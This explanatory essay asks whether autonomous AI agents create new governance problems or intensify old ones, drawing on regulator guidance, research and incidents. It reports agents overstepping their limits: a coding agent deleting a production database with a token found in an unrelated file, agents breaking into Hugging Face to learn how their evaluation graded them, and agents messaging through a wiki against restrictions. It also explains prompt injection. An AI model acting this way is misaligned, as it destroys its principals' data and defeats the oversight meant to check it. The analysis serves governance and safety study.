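# Do autonomous AI agents intensify existing governance problems? Speed, oversight and attribution

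## What changes when an AI system acts, and what would make a governance problem new?

An AI agent is a language model with software around it that plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats until it meets a goal. A chatbot leaves the user to act on its answer, whereas an agent can send the email, alter the database record or make the payment itself. Its mistakes can therefore take effect without a person acting on them, which is why agents have drawn the attention of regulators, lawyers and the companies that deploy them. Most of the worry concerns speed, oversight and attribution. Agents can act faster than the checks on them, people review less of what agents do, and harm becomes harder to trace to a particular agent, an owner or a liable party. Institutions have faced all of these problems before, on trading floors and in large bureaucracies, which raises the question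 of whether agents create a new kind of governance problem or intensify existing ones.

### The loop and the parts around the model

Suppose an online retailer gives an agent the job of handling refunds, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent first produces a plan to find the order, check the refund policy, decide, and reply. It then acts by querying the order database, and observes from the result that the courier delivered a $40 kettle nine days ago. It plans again, perhaps asks the customer for a photograph, issues the payment, confirms that the payment went through, and stops. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute study prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if it has this loop of planning, acting and observing. The loop allows the software to try another route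 when one fails, but it also means that nobody wrote down the full sequence of steps in advance. They caution that saying an agent "plans" means only that it produces output that would count as planning if it came from a person.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as guidance for organisations deploying agents. The framework has the fullest list of an agent's parts, with eight entries. The model does the reasoning. Instructions, in ordinary language, give the agent its role and limits ("refund only items bought in the last thirty days"). Memory holds earlier conversations and reference material. Planning is the model's trained ability to output a series of steps. Tools connect the agent to the order database and the payment system, and without them it could only produce text. Protocols are standard formats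 for exchanging messages with tools and other agents. Controls limit what the agent may do, and logs record what it did.

Where a control is placed matters in practice. Suppose the retailer wants no refund above $200. It can write that rule into the agent's instructions, or it can set the payment tool to reject any larger sum. IMDA prefers the second option because a model may lose track of an instruction, or a dishonest customer may get it to ignore one, but the tool would still reject the payment. For risks that a fixed rule can't cover, such as abusive language, which takes too many forms, IMDA accepts a filter that is itself a model.

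Such loops existed before language models. Reid and colleagues point out that chess engines and self-driving cars have them too. Language models differ in being more general. The model that handles refunds could also write code or negotiate with a supplier if it had other tools.

### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's action-space is easy to confuse with its autonomy. Its action-space is the range of things its tools and permissions allow it to do. Its autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a person approving each step. A refund agent that can only read order records has a small action-space even if nobody ever reviews its work, while one that can pay any sum from the company's account has a large action-space even if a clerk approves every payment.

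The retailer can therefore make the agent safer by removing a tool or adding a person. The agent loses some usefulness once when a tool is removed, while adding a person takes human time at every transaction, so the total time grows with the number of transactions. Some agents also have an action-space that is hard to narrow at all. A computer-use agent works through a screen and a browser, as an employee does, so it can reach more or less whatever an employee at that keyboard could.

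For autonomy, IMDA sets out four levels of human involvement. Applied to refunds, they look like this:

| IMDA's level | What the person does | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | A clerk approves each lookup, message and payment |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | The agent looks up orders alone; a clerk approves each payment |
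| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, and steps in at failures | The agent pays up to $200 alone; a clerk approves anything larger |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit afterwards | The agent pays every refund; someone samples the logs at the end of the month |

IMDA adapted these from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, which names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can read the activity logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch. The same label can mean different things in different schemes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scale on which the AI is the "consultant" and contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scheme the user is the consultant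 and the agent takes the lead.

The practice of grading machines by their autonomy long predates AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. Engineers therefore have decades of experience with handing some decisions to a machine and keeping others.

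A single company often uses several levels at once. Dayos, a Singapore automation firm whose practice IMDA describes, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether human review at each step was realistic. The agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This is the company's own account, and mistakes in IT requests are relatively easy to fix. Dayos can reverse a mistaken password reset in minutes, but a retailer that pays a fraudster may never recover the money.

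### Governance, oversight and attribution

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The developer builds the model, the deployer adapts it and puts it into service, and the user gives it a task. In the refund case, an AI company is the developer, and the retailer is both deployer and principal.

Reid and colleagues define governance as the standing arrangements through which a principal directs, constrains and oversees its agents and remains accountable for what they do. Laws and regulators influence those arrangements from outside. A common arrangement is the checkpoint, where work stops until a person, or a program acting for them, approves it. IMDA recommends checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when an agent does something unusual, and suggests that users might add their own, for instance on purchases above a certain price.

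Oversight means watching what an agent does, understanding it, and being able to intervene in time, which is more demanding than operating a checkpoint. A clerk who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day without reading is operating a checkpoint but not overseeing the agent. Oversight may also be possible without any checkpoints, if a supervisor has a live log and a working off switch and can act before the damage is done.

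Attribution has three senses, and mixing them causes much confusion. Suppose the retailer adds another agent, which protects revenue by blocking large refunds (IMDA mentions such a pair as an example of agents working against each other). Some customers also send their own agents to file claims. The retailer then discovers that it has paid three thousand refunds for goods that were never broken.

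Causal attribution means identifying which agent produced the outcome, and at which step. The support agent may have misread the photographs, or the revenue agent may have passed along the wrong limit. Identity attribution means identifying the people or organisations behind the agents that filed the claims. Legal attribution means deciding who is liable for the loss, and the candidates include the retailer, the developer, any firm that supplied the agent ready-made, and the claimants. Settling one of these questions may leave the others unresolved. The logs might show exactly which outside agent sent the forged photographs but not who owns it. Even if everyone's identity were known, a court would still have to decide who pays.

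### How many firms and people use agents

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40% of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. These figures probably overstate adoption among businesses in general. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents reported regular use of AI of some kind, but US Census Bureau data for October 2026 show that only 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees had used any AI in the previous two weeks (charted in Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The two surveys cover different populations, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that McKinsey's respondents come disproportionately from companies that are keen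 on AI.

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said only about a quarter of them use it daily, according to Сизов's *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026). Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026) reports that Muse also shops for its users and that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on sales the agent helps to complete.

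Firms still give their agents fairly modest powers. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, they found mostly internal agents, whose output a person or a software test can check, and narrow customer-facing agents on tight scripts. Firms seldom deliberately connected agents across departments. An agent free to decide refunds on its own would have been unusual among these firms. Consumers who install personal agents, however, don't need a risk department's approval.

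### A test for "intensified" and "new"

A usable test of whether a governance problem is new has to look at remedies. Agents intensify an existing problem if its known remedy still works when people apply it more widely, earlier or faster. They create a new problem if they remove an assumption the remedy depends on, so that more of the same remedy does not help. Reid and colleagues draw a similar line when they call some failures "genuinely new", though IMDA describes the risks themselves as "familiar".

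A case without AI shows how to apply the test. A clothing chain loses money because some clerks refund their friends for clothes that nobody returned. To remedy this, the chain requires a different clerk to inspect the returned garment and approve the refund, and has staff count the stock every month. Both remedies rest on the assumption that a genuine return puts an object back in the shop.

If the chain grows from one shop to three hundred, the problem intensifies, with more clerks, more false refunds and larger losses. But each shop can have its own approving clerk and stock count, and these catch false refunds in the three-hundredth shop about as well as they did in the first.

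Suppose the company starts selling sewing patterns as downloads. A customer who "returns" a download sends nothing back and may keep a copy. The approving clerk has nothing to inspect, and the stock count is the same whether or not the refund was honest. The assumption no longer holds, so doing more of what worked before, such as adding clerks, would not help. By this test the problem is new, and the company needs a different kind of remedy, such as cutting off access to the file before it pays the refund.

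A problem is new only if all the known remedies fail, not just the one a company happens to use. If the stock count had still worked for downloads, the approving clerk's failure would not have been enough to make the problem new. A new problem is also not necessarily more serious than an old one. Ordinary theft across three hundred shops may cost far more than a handful of dishonest download refunds.

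The hard cases are those where a difference in degree is difficult to tell from a difference in kind. If one clerk can check a hundred refunds a day and an agent issues ten thousand, the retailer needs a hundred clerks. That is expensive, but the remedy is the same, so the problem is intensified. If the agent settles each refund in under a second and nobody can recall the money, no number of clerks reading the log afterwards will stop a bad payment. The old remedy assumed that a person could read the claim before the money left, and in this deployment nobody can. The retailer could restore that assumption by holding every payment until a clerk has read the claim, but this would bring back the queue that it bought the agent to get rid of. An assumption that deployers give up for convenience and could restore is weaker evidence of a new problem than one that no deployer can restore.

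## Who says the problems are old, and who says they are new?

Regulators and researchers who write about agents seldom say how they decide whether a problem is new, so the remedy they recommend is usually the best guide to their position. Some would apply existing rules with adjustments. Others expect agents to strain institutions that already struggle with ordinary software, or argue that certain long-standing practices stop working when an agent replaces a person.

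### Existing principles, adjusted for agents

Singapore's IMDA argues that the problems are familiar because an agent inherits the weaknesses of both ordinary software and language models. Attackers have long typed database commands into web forms to extract a site's records, and an agent that passes text to a database is open to the same attack. Language models hallucinate (output plausible falsehoods), leak data, show bias, and can follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in the text they process, which is known as prompt injection. IMDA treats an agent's planning, tools and protocols as new places where these known faults can appear. An agent that hallucinates may call the right tool with the wrong figures. In IMDA's supply-chain example, an agent makes up an inventory number, which causes later steps to order far too much stock or too little.

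IMDA holds that transparency, accountability and fairness still apply, but that organisations must translate these principles for agents. Its advice on OpenClaw is an example. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people instruct through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack, and its makers launched it with few security controls. IMDA advises organisations to keep it away from critical systems and to use several narrow agents instead of one with access to everything. It also advises them to give the agent its own credentials, log what it does, and attempt forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work. Nearly all of these measures resemble the way IT departments already handle contractors and new software.

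IMDA revised the framework in May 2026 after hearing from more than sixty companies. In the revised text, IMDA acknowledges that agents' speed makes it difficult to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm, and that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. It leaves open how far the risks of systems with several agents differ in kind. In one of its examples, pricing agents from competing firms might settle on high prices although nobody told them to collude. Researchers have already studied this behaviour in simpler pricing algorithms.

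In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a review of the peer-reviewed academic literature, Raji and Bashir (2026) similarly conclude that existing ethical principles and privacy laws apply to agents, although the approach may have to differ in some instances. They also found little empirical evidence. From more than 3,000 search results they kept 21 papers, and they class only one as empirical, a study of practitioners' views on agents in business processes. Most of the others are conceptual or legal. Raji and Bashir excluded another 33 publications that were not peer reviewed, so there may be more evidence than their count suggests.

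### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument for older remedies in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. But they argue that safety depends on how much power people give a system, and that people have many ways to limit that power however capable the system becomes.

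Most of these methods come from other branches of engineering. Cybersecurity has the principle of least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the access its task requires. Safety engineers use fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers, which stop it when some measure crosses a threshold. User interface designers make actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such techniques "equally applicable to AI". They have much less faith in asking a person to approve every action, because the person either approves actions without checking them or slows the product so much that a less careful rival wins. But they regard that as one extreme form of oversight. Audits, and monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, are far less burdensome.

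They apply the same reasoning to speed. They argue that few tasks outside games such as chess demand reactions faster than a person's. When a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and people keep control of the whole.

Narayanan and Kapoor use history to argue that competitive pressure won't necessarily make companies drop the safeguards. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and airlines all went through periods of cutting corners on safety, because other people bore the consequences. They stopped once regulation made the companies bear those consequences themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor's recent example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, pulled ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. They think the link between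 safety and success in that industry was causal, though a few companies are a small sample from which to infer it.

Events in 2026 challenged this view. Hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Other agents under evaluation used an old wiki to exchange messages despite restrictions on doing so. Security practitioners mostly blamed poor precautions, while AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend).

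Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, largely side with the security practitioners. They argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. However, they reject the idea that thirty-year-old security methods will be enough in the future. They say that keeping control of agents as they become more capable is an unsolved problem, which needs new research, usable tools, and changes inside companies so that staff adopt the tools.

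Kapoor and Narayanan also list what they got wrong. They had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, and been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The last mistake bears most directly on whether old remedies are enough. A remedy can still work even if companies neglect it, so neglect alone does not make the problem new. But in the 2025 essay they had predicted that market forces would do the most to keep people in control, and those forces had not led OpenAI to take even the precautions that were already available. Kapoor and Narayanan also note that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. They had expected such warning signs to come early.

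Their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), calls for more change in institutions. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They see institutions as a source of stability, but one that needs serious reform. They criticise both those who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and those who expect superintelligence to sweep the rules away. In medicine, for example, they agree that clinical trials hold back new cures more than drug discovery does, but think the useful question is how to make trials faster. They call resilience, society's ability to cope with harm when it comes, the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

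The emphasis has therefore shifted since 2025 from existing techniques towards research and reform. The conviction remains that people can deal with agents as they have with other technologies, by identifying specific risks and strengthening the defences against each.

### Existing weaknesses made worse

Others place the difficulty in the organisations that deploy agents. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, asked whether public agencies could govern agents with their existing arrangements. They drew up a list of requirements for responsible deployment from a literature review, including a clear division of responsibility between departments, a way to see what the agent is doing, testing before launch, security, and independent audits. They learned how the agencies they studied govern digital projects today from six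 semi-structured interviews with German officials at three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency.

Governance was well established mainly where the law requires it, as with data protection. Specialist units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility are separate from the departments that run projects and can veto those projects. Project teams approach them when something changes, such as when a team wants to process a new kind of data or move from a trial to an internal prototype. After approval, the agencies generally do not treat governance as a continuing process. Interviewees often described the relationship between project teams and specialists as adversarial, and some said that teams reduced a project's scope before the specialists saw it. Only one interviewee knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority specifically over AI.

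Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents intensify three difficulties in this system. The first is continuous oversight. Approval at each milestone suits software that changes a few times a year, but an agent produces events constantly. If each event requires a conversation between the department using the agent and a specialist unit elsewhere, the already prohibitive burden of communication rises steeply. They conclude that the departments using agents must do much of the oversight themselves.

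The second difficulty is expertise. To judge whether an agent has handled a benefits claim properly, an official needs to know the benefits rules and understand how the agent works. But agencies tend to keep the two kinds of knowledge in separate units. Interviewees said that staff outside the digital units often have limited digital skills and heavy workloads, and see new oversight duties as a burden. Schmitz and colleagues add that the technology may influence how these officials use their discretion, so some central oversight will probably have to remain.

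The third difficulty is coordination between departments. An agency assigns responsibility by department, but an agent can draw on several departments' databases. Interviewees already complained about this problem in ordinary digital projects.

In all three cases the usual remedy fails in its present form, but agencies already have another. Interviewees who worked in cross-functional steering teams, where governance specialists help manage the project from within, reported more successful projects and smoother approvals. Adding more milestone approvals would not help, but "intensified" is still the right word for what Schmitz and colleagues describe, because a known alternative remains.

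The sample is only six officials, all of whom came through a certificate course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated, so they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Schmitz and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to other countries' administrations. The interview findings concern digital projects in general, and the researchers inferred from them how agents would affect administrations. The inference is reasonable, since a system that struggles with occasional changes will probably struggle more with constant ones, but the study did not measure what happened when an agency put an agent to work.

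### Practices that extend and practices that break

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, says in *Data protection and privacy risks* (January 2026) that many of the issues agents raise resemble those of other AI, but that agents could worsen some of them and introduce new ones.

Inaccuracy is an existing problem that agents make worse. Language models were already inventing facts about people before anyone connected them to tools. An agent can also write an invented fact into a database, keep it in memory or pass it to another agent, so that one error affects many later decisions. The problem of defining a purpose is closer to new. Data protection law requires an organisation to be clear about why it collects personal information and to use it in ways people would reasonably expect. An agent with an open-ended goal may find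 a use that its developers never anticipated, or infer something sensitive, such as a person's health, that nobody asked it to infer. The organisation may therefore be unable to say in advance how it will use the information.

ICO is clear that agents are not legal entities and that an organisation remains responsible for how it uses personal information, even if it tries to blame the software. Developers and deployers control whether to deploy an agent and how much risk to tolerate, though ICO accepts that they don't fully control how it behaves.

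Reid and colleagues distinguish more sharply between practices that carry over to agents and those that do not. Organisations have always had to coordinate imperfect people, so they give each role only the permissions it needs, make sure that whoever initiates a large payment cannot also approve it, keep audit trails and check their suppliers. Reid and colleagues see no need to reinvent these practices, only to extend them to agents. Other practices depend on the worker being human and stop working when an agent takes over, for instance because failures spread faster than people can step in or because the threat of dismissal does not deter software.

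They regard four practices as especially exposed: attribution, oversight, evaluation, and authorisation (ensuring that each agent acts on a mandate from its principal). Authorisation shows how an extended practice comes under strain. With one agent, a company checks that each action falls within the permissions it granted. If that agent can create others, the company must also ensure that the new agents generally receive only part of the first agent's authority, and must govern them until it retires them. Managers face a similar problem when their staff delegate work, but staff cannot create new colleagues during a task.

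How far existing governance fails depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems run by a single organisation, systems shared by several organisations under agreed rules, and open environments with no common authority. At each step, the deploying company can apply fewer of the necessary controls itself.

Circuit breakers illustrate this, and they also show where Reid and colleagues differ from Narayanan and Kapoor. Both groups recommend them, and Reid and colleagues agree that the technique is well understood, citing financial markets as the model. But a failure that spread through several marketplaces and the identity services they rely on would require a halt across all of them. No single operator could order one, and an operator that tried might lack legal protection for the interruption. The technique requires an authority over the whole venue, which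 an open environment lacks. A government or a standards body might still create such an authority, so the missing assumption could perhaps be restored, though no deployer could do it alone.

Much of this analysis is about the future, since firms still rarely connect their agents. Reid and colleagues chose to study only failures that arise between agents, where new problems are most likely to appear. IMDA's recommendations and most of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples concern systems that one organisation can restrict, test and switch off. Some of the disagreement over whether the problems are "familiar" or "genuinely new" comes from people looking at different deployments.

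### What the word "new" refers to

Some of the disagreement is also about wording. IMDA warns of "new risks" in its summary, but a few pages later calls the risks "familiar" and says only their sources are new. Schmitz and colleagues write of "novel governance challenges" when they list what agents require, and of "intensified versions" of existing challenges when they state their findings. Neither text really contradicts itself, because "new" and "novel" describe different things in different passages.

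Suppose a customer sends the retailer's refund agent a photograph of a broken kettle containing a hidden written instruction to refund $2,000. The loss would be ordinary fraud, but its cause would be new, since no clerk would obey writing hidden in a picture. The payment tool's $200 cap would block the refund, and companies have long set such limits for junior staff. One person could call this a new risk and another a familiar one, and they might still agree on everything the retailer should do.

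The claim that existing principles remain valid is similarly loose, because almost any remedy still applies if described generally enough. The principle that someone must be accountable holds for every technology, but a rule that a supervisor reads each file before it goes out may not. Reid and colleagues want oversight to rely less on passing problems up to a person and more on automatic guardrails, and they present this as a response to something new. IMDA recommends many of the same guardrails but presents them as adaptations of principles that still hold. Finding out whether the two disagree requires comparing particular procedures and checking whether each still works.

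### Disagreements about facts

Some real differences remain even in a comparison that specific, including whether people can still intervene in time. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, expect tasks that need superhuman speed to be rare and narrow tools to cover them. Reid and colleagues expect agents to overwhelm any oversight that depends on problems reaching a person at human pace, and IMDA has similar doubts about stopping harmful actions as they happen. The comparison with a nuclear reactor holds only where engineers can say in advance what should trigger the shutdown. They can do this for payments by setting a limit, but it is much harder to write a rule that stops an agent from sending a customer a polite, well-written and misleading email. Whether people can intervene in time therefore depends on how much of the harm agents do is recognisable by a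 fixed rule, and on how soon the harm becomes irreversible.

There is more agreement about review, and hardly anyone defends having a person approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor predict rubber-stamping, and IMDA worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it, especially after it has been reliable. They differ on what should replace constant approval. IMDA would keep people at selected checkpoints and have organisations regularly audit whether those people still exercise judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on monitoring that calls in a person only when needed. ICO is unsure whether organisations will manage to monitor growing numbers of agents, and suggests they may have to rely on other agents to do it. These expectations can be tested by measuring how much people actually review and how many mistakes they catch.

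The last difference concerns tracing. The ICO says organisations already have the technical means to review what an agent does, live or afterwards, but that splitting work among several specialised agents could make decisions much harder to follow. Reid and colleagues treat tracing a single agent's actions as a matter of keeping records, but say that several agents together can produce an outcome that no single faulty step explains.

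Narayanan and Kapoor's own historical examples suggest why attribution matters for their position. When a car's design causes a crash, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Harm from social media feeds is much harder to attribute. Researchers still dispute it, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. If agents turn out to resemble social media, the companies that deploy them will face much weaker market pressure to be cautious than Waymo did.

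## How fast do agents act, and which safeguards does that speed defeat?

A refund agent can look up an order, judge the claim and send the money before a clerk could finish reading the customer's email. Speed can cause trouble in three ways. An agent may complete an irreversible act before anyone can object. It may make many smaller mistakes before anyone notices. And agents and their uses may change faster than institutions revise their rules.

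Simple arithmetic describes the pile-up of acts:

acts before a stop = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

Suppose the retailer's agent misreads a new policy and starts paying every claim, at two payments a second. The staff take three minutes to notice, ninety seconds to decide that the payments are wrong, and thirty seconds to shut the agent off. In those five minutes, the agent sends 600 payments. Halving either the rate or the total time would cut the number to 300, and an automatic limit that stops the agent after ten seconds would cut it to 20. Ten copies of the agent with the same misreading would send 6,000 over the full five minutes. The formula assumes a steady rate, and it counts acts rather than harm, so 600 mistaken refunds of $5 count for more than a single one of $5,000, even though they cost less in total.

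An agent's rate of action hardly matters for a single act that becomes irreversible. People can undo the act only if they notice it, decide what to do and respond before it becomes final. If a bank will recall a payment for up to an hour, a five-minute response is fast enough, but no person can respond in time to a payment that becomes final in a second.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The database held its customers' live data. Most of this account comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system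 for testing changes, when it encountered a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.

To do so it needed an API token, a string of characters that authorises a program to send commands to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed storage to be deleted. The agent sent one command, and nine seconds later, by Crane's account, the database was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

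Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage and a two-day recovery. But in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long Railway had gone without giving an answer, and the rental firms were working again by then, with large gaps in their records. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

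Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and sent the deletion command, that Railway's system carried it out at once, and that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The nature of the task, the unrelated file and the nine seconds come only from Crane, who does not explain exactly what the nine seconds measure. Crane also published the agent's "confession", which listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the cause. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, has an AI-generated summary and adds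 no independent confirmation.

### Could a person have done it as quickly?

One reply to Crane is that a person with the same token could have deleted the database just as fast. A Railway customer apparently did something similar on 13 April, eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) told the company's support forum that they had two conflicting volumes and deleted the wrong one with the same command. The customer wrote "I deleted" and mentioned no agent. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was permanent. The 48-hour period for undoing a deletion applied only to deletions made through the dashboard, the web pages on which people usually manage their projects.

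So what set PocketOS apart was how the command came about, not how fast it ran. The forum customer meant to delete a volume and chose the wrong one, whereas nobody at PocketOS wanted to delete anything. Abdelwahab observes that a person running a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. A hurried engineer might also borrow a token from an unrelated file, but most would probably ask a colleague first. None of these accounts can show whether agents delete the wrong thing more often than people doing the same tasks. Another forum customer, johanstivenrengifo, complained in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that Railway's built-in agent had deleted a database when asked to analyse a connection error, but no reply confirmed it.

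Critics also argued that PocketOS should have limited what the agent could reach, but Crane and Railway disagree about whether it could have. Crane says that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab says that customers could already restrict a token to one project or environment, though the process made the broadest token the easiest to create. A token restricted to staging would have kept the agent away from the live data. But PocketOS had created this token to manage domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, the token would have needed access to production anyway. In that case, only a restriction by type of action, such as allowing changes to domains but not to storage, would have prevented the loss, and the ordinary tokens on Abdelwahab's list don't have one.

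The case for delayed deletion is stronger. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so the delay would have given PocketOS far more time than it needed. A delay also works even if nobody foresaw why a person or an agent might delete the wrong volume.

Typed confirmation is a weaker safeguard against agents. Many websites make people type the name of whatever they are about to delete, to give them a moment to reconsider, but an agent can fill in the name as easily as any other text. Crane therefore wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a person. By the test of old remedies, the problem at PocketOS is an intensified one, because delays and separately stored backups still work even where typed confirmation does not. Delays and backups help less with acts that take effect on arrival.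 A company can hold an email for an hour before sending it, but it cannot undo the effect of a false promise once a customer has read it.

### Two trading failures

Fast actions piled up in financial markets long before language models existed. The best-documented case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which the staffs of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), jointly investigated. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their report.

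At 2:32 p.m., with the market already unsettled, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, because it sold partly by hand and used programs that also considered price and time.

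High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within moments, bought many of the first contracts and were soon trading them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised trading volume, which made the fund company's program sell faster. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. None of this required a malfunction. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared individual transactions that day with those of the previous three days and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell.

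The failure at Knight Capital, a large American broker, on 1 August 2012 began with a malfunction. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, and a technician missed one. That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a marker in the new orders switched it on. The program no longer had the counter that stopped it once an order was filled, so it kept sending more orders. From 212 customer orders, Knight's system produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

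Knight's staff spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do after they had noticed the problem. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians then searched for the cause while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then began to produce the same error. Knight had no procedure to tell its staff when to disconnect.

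### Pauses, limits and kill switches

During the flash crash, the exchange's software stopped the fall in the E-mini. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that a falling price can set off a chain of stop orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level. If such a chain would carry the price outside a set range, six index points for the E-mini, the exchange suspends trading for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The market then reopens with an auction like the one that starts each day.

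The five-second pause came at 2:45:28 p.m., and prices steadied when trading resumed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with bringing buyers back. It has an interest in saying so, but the regulators' staffs also found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. No person could have studied the market in five seconds or chosen when to stop it, but people had set the threshold for the pause beforehand.

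Other pauses are long enough for people to think. Trading in an individual American stock stops for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a band around the average price of the previous five minutes and does not move back within 15 seconds, according to the investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. IFLR's *PRIMER* describes the rules for the whole market: falls of 7% and 13% from the previous day's close each pause trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next day.

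Pauses can also do damage. In the second half of the flash crash, many trading firms' programs paused automatically so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was prudent, but so many firms withdrew that some stocks had almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their levels minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled these trades after the close.

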